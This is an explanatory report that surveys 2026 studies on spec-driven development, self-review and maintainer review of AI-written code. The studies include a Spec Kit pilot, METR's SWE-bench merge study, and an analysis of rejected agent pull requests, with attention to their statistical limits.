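*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) followed 14 engineers in three web-development teams at one company. All already used AI coding assistants, mainly GitHub Copilot and tools based on Claude. They worked as usual for two months and then used Spec Kit on medium- and high-impact changes for two months.

| | Before Spec Kit | With Spec Kit |
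|---|---|---|
| Typical time to deliver a feature | 8–12 working days | 6–9 working days |
| Late hotfixes per sprint | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| Rollbacks per month | 2–4 | 0–1 |
| Changed lines reverted within two weeks | 12–18% | 6–10% |
| Time to write the spec and plan | None | 45–90 minutes per medium feature |

(A hotfix is an urgent repair to live software, a rollback returns the software to an earlier version, and a sprint is a short, fixed period of work.)

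Every measure of reliability improved, but the pilot can't show how much of the improvement was due to the specs. No team worked without Spec Kit during the second period, so better models or easier work could have produced the same improvement. The teams' constitutions also set testing requirements, so extra tests may have prevented some of the hotfixes. Farrag calls the pilot illustrative and gives only approximate ranges, taken from the company's records after the fact. The pilot does show that experienced teams can adopt Spec Kit without an obvious loss of speed or reliability.

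Farrag's figures allow a rough estimate of whether writing specs saved time overall. He estimates that a hotfix takes two to four hours of a senior engineer's time. At the midpoints of his ranges, the teams had 2.5 fewer hotfixes per sprint, which would save 7.5 hours, enough to write six or seven specs. Fourteen engineers could easily start more features than that in a sprint. The reduction in hotfixes alone may therefore not have saved as much time as the specs took to write, though fewer rollbacks and less rework would also save time.

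### Is it the spec or the extra thought?

A spec might help only because it makes the model think before it codes. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) tested this with a control that most accounts of spec-driven development lack, in which models reasoned about unusual cases before coding but wrote no spec. On simple, single-function tasks, two strong models passed 59 percent when they went straight to code, 92 percent when they wrote a spec first, and 95 percent when they only reasoned first.

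The results were different on a harder task, a banking service with 20 rules, such as not moving the money twice when a transfer request is repeated. A weak model scored 23.8 percent when it went straight to code, and the same when it wrote a spec and the code in response to a single prompt. It scored 45 percent when it wrote the spec and then implemented it in a fresh step. A strong model that already did well on the task gained only about two points from a spec.

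The gain for the weak model could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18 with a sample of four), and the better method also gave the model a second pass at the problem. Still, the small gain for the strong model fits Taghavi and Bhavani's experiment, where the full Spec Kit workflow barely changed the score.

### 201 corrections before anyone ran the program

Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, describes a much larger job. He maintains an extension of about 718,000 lines for the VS Code editor. The extension ended an AI request when the user closed the panel showing it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to keep running, and the reopened panel to continue the same stream of text with nothing lost or repeated. Much of the code assumed that the panel stayed open, and no test covered the new behavior.

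Abenhaïm used GPT-5.6 Sol in his own company's agent. The agent wrote a specification and then checked it against the existing code in 14 rounds, each in a separate session. It made about 85 corrections, and the number of files the change was expected to affect grew from 110 to 160. Abenhaïm then froze the spec. The agent wrote the code and fixed the errors reported by the compiler and the unit tests. It then compared the code with the frozen spec in 17 further rounds and made 116 more corrections.

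Nobody reviewed the code, and no person ran the program until those rounds were over. It worked the first time, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions. The job took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

The 201 corrections fixed ambiguities and departures from the planned design as well as bugs. About 25 of the 85 spec corrections are estimates because some records were lost. Nobody independently checked whether the corrections were needed, and some may have fixed problems caused by earlier ones.

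Abenhaïm stopped when two rounds in a row found nothing. The last five code rounds made 4, 4, 10, 0 and 0 corrections, which is less reassuring than a gradual decline to zero would have been. The fifteenth round, which made 10 corrections, may have fixed the last of the faults, or the two sessions after it, which used the same model, may have missed the same remaining ones.

This single case shows that an agent can complete a difficult change with a spec, repeated checks and no human code review. It doesn't show how often this would work, or whether two rounds would have done as well as seventeen. Abenhaïm also designed the agent himself and didn't try the same job with any other agent.

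Even after 14 rounds of work on the spec, the code needed 116 corrections to match it. The spec was perhaps more useful as a fixed standard for finding the agent's mistakes than as a way to prevent them.

### Reviewing code with and without a spec

If that is the main use of a spec, reviewers who have one should find more errors. InfoQ tested this with five software reviewers, who had three to ten years of experience, and two AI-written versions of the banking service. One version departed from the approved spec in 11 known places and the other in 10. The reviewers couldn't run the code. Each checked one version with the spec and design documents and the other with only a description of its public functions.

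| | With the spec | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Departures found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings tied to a particular rule | 81% | 0% |
| Time per review | 48.4 minutes | 26.7 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The spec made almost no difference to how many departures the reviewers found. The second row was bound to favor the spec, since reviewers without one had no rules to cite. But citing a rule has some practical value, because reviewers without a spec kept writing that they "could not tell whether the behavior was intended", and a developer might reasonably ignore such a comment.

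Five people are too few to rule out a real difference in detection. The same comparison with three language models, across 90 reviews, gave detection rates of 37.6 percent with the spec and 37.7 percent without it. Banking may also be a poor test of the idea, because an experienced reviewer already knows that a transfer shouldn't create money. Whether a shop's discount covers sale goods may be a better test, because nobody could work that out from general knowledge.

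The extra time could also have gone to a second reviewer. Two people reviewing without the spec would need about 53 minutes in total, not much more than one person with it. If their misses were independent, together they would find about 77 percent of the departures. They would probably miss many of the same ones, so the true figure would be lower.

### A fresh session for the reviewer

A team that can't spare a second person can ask the model to review its own work. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether the model reviews better in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Song added five errors to each, for 150 in all. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four arrangements.

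| Reviewer | What it had in its context | Errors found | Findings that matched an added error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Subagent | The original request and the work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

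The fresh session significantly outperformed only one alternative, a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), and the review language also differed between those two arrangements. Its leads over the subagent (p = 0.057) and over a single review in the same session (p = 0.26) could be due to chance.

The first version of Song's paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. It based its tests on the first of the three runs, the only one in which the fresh session did best. Song later found that, in one run of same-session reviews, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. He couldn't confirm that they were the model's unedited output, so he excluded the run.

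*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reuses the data and points out another problem. The fresh reviewer saw neither the user's request nor the conversation, so comparing it with a single same-session review changes two things at once.

A shared context is still likely to cause shared mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent decides early in a session that TEN applies to everything in the basket. When the agent reviews its function later, that decision is still in its context and the code matches it, so the agent may treat it as a requirement instead of questioning it. Song calls this anchoring, meaning that early information has too much influence on later judgments. He also cites an experiment by Tsui on 14 open-source models without step-by-step reasoning. On average, they had a "blind spot" rate of 64.5 percent for errors in their own output, though they corrected the same errors when the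 text came from outside.

Reviewing code in a fresh session removes the earlier conversation, but the model still has the same training. If it tends to miss the case where a customer has no discount code, it may miss that case again during review. Without the request or a spec, a fresh reviewer also can't catch the failure to exempt sale goods.

All four arrangements found fewer than a third of the errors Song had added. Most of the problems they reported were not among those errors, though some may have been real. Results were better for code, with an F1 of 40.7 percent in the fresh session and 37.0 percent for one review in the same session.

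More rounds of review don't necessarily help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes a later experiment by Song in which a second round increased false alarms by 62 percent and made the overall result worse. This gives reason to doubt some of Abenhaïm's later corrections, although his reviewers had a frozen spec to compare the code with. It also makes Abdo and Brom's audit harder to interpret, because the reviewer nearly always found a defect and nobody checked whether the defects were real.

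### What maintainers would reject

Human reviewers can object to things that tests don't measure. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by AI models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). The changes addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

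Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted about 68 percent of these. METR treated that rate as the highest a model could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than under the benchmark's automatic grading.

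METR sorted the maintainers' main reasons for rejecting changes into three categories: the change didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many of the rejections were for basic errors in how the code worked. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, many failures shifted from failing the automatic tests to failing only on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

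This is good evidence that passing tests isn't enough to satisfy a project's maintainers. It is weaker evidence about how many real errors review catches, because the same maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their projects had already accepted. They also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks.

The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments the way human contributors normally do. METR therefore doesn't claim that they couldn't produce acceptable changes, and thinks better prompts might solve many of the problems. Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is more than a year old, and current models may do better. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

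### Why agents' pull requests fail

METR paid its maintainers to look at every change, but many changes in ordinary projects never get that attention. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Teams merged 71.5 percent of them, with rates ranging from 43.0 percent for Copilot to 82.6 percent for Codex. The study doesn't compare the agents on the same tasks, so these rates don't rank their ability. Documentation changes had the highest merge rate, at 84 percent, compared with 64 percent for bug fixes and 55 percent for changes meant to make a program faster.

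The researchers then read 600 of the rejected pull requests to find the main reason for each.

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human involvement | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect code | 19 |
| Incomplete code | 15 |
| Other reasons | 35 |
| No longer available | 38 |

Only 34 of the 600 rejected pull requests failed mainly because the code was incorrect or incomplete in some way other than a failed build or test. This count doesn't measure how often reviewers find errors, because the sample excludes any pull request that the team merged after a reviewer found a bug and the agent fixed it.

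The table does show that much depends on events outside the code. An agent can follow its procedure perfectly and still submit work that somebody else has already done. A spec wouldn't necessarily prevent this, but searching the open pull requests first might. Each additional failed automatic check was also associated with about 15 percent lower odds of a merge, though the failure may not always have been the reason for the rejection.

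### The cost of reading the code

The 228 pull requests without meaningful human involvement suggest that reviewers' attention is already scarce. Farrag cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which a 98 percent rise in merged pull requests coincided with a 91 percent rise in review time, while the companies' overall delivery stayed flat. These figures don't prove that AI caused the extra review time. But if agents let each developer produce more changes, teams have to review more of them or leave some unread.

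Working out why a change failed takes a while. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 hours classifying 326 unmerged bug fixes by agents, or roughly 18 minutes each, including the time spent developing their 12 categories.

Large changes are harder to review. In the Ehsani study, rejected pull requests tended to change more lines and more files than merged ones. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Abenhaïm's main commit added 23,663 lines. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 47 hours to read just the additions, while the agent finished the job in three days. Abenhaïm decided that reading the commit line by line was unrealistic, and he only skimmed the spec.

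Other developers under the same pressure may click "approve" without saying that they haven't read the change. A team that counts approvals could therefore believe its review stage is working when nobody has time to review changes properly.

Farrag and InfoQ suggest saving the most demanding steps for work where mistakes would do the most harm. For a small, self-contained change whose risks are only cosmetic, Farrag would let the agent write the code and have a developer review it afterwards. For a change that affects several parts of a system, he wants an approved spec or set of tests before the agent starts, and for payments and personal data he would also put the safety rules in the project's constitution. InfoQ suggests skipping the spec for throwaway scripts and for tasks the model reliably gets right the first time.

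Neither source has tested its advice against a simpler rule, such as reviewing everything briefly. Size alone would be a poor guide to how closely to review code, though, because the shop's discount function has four lines in its body but determines what every customer pays.
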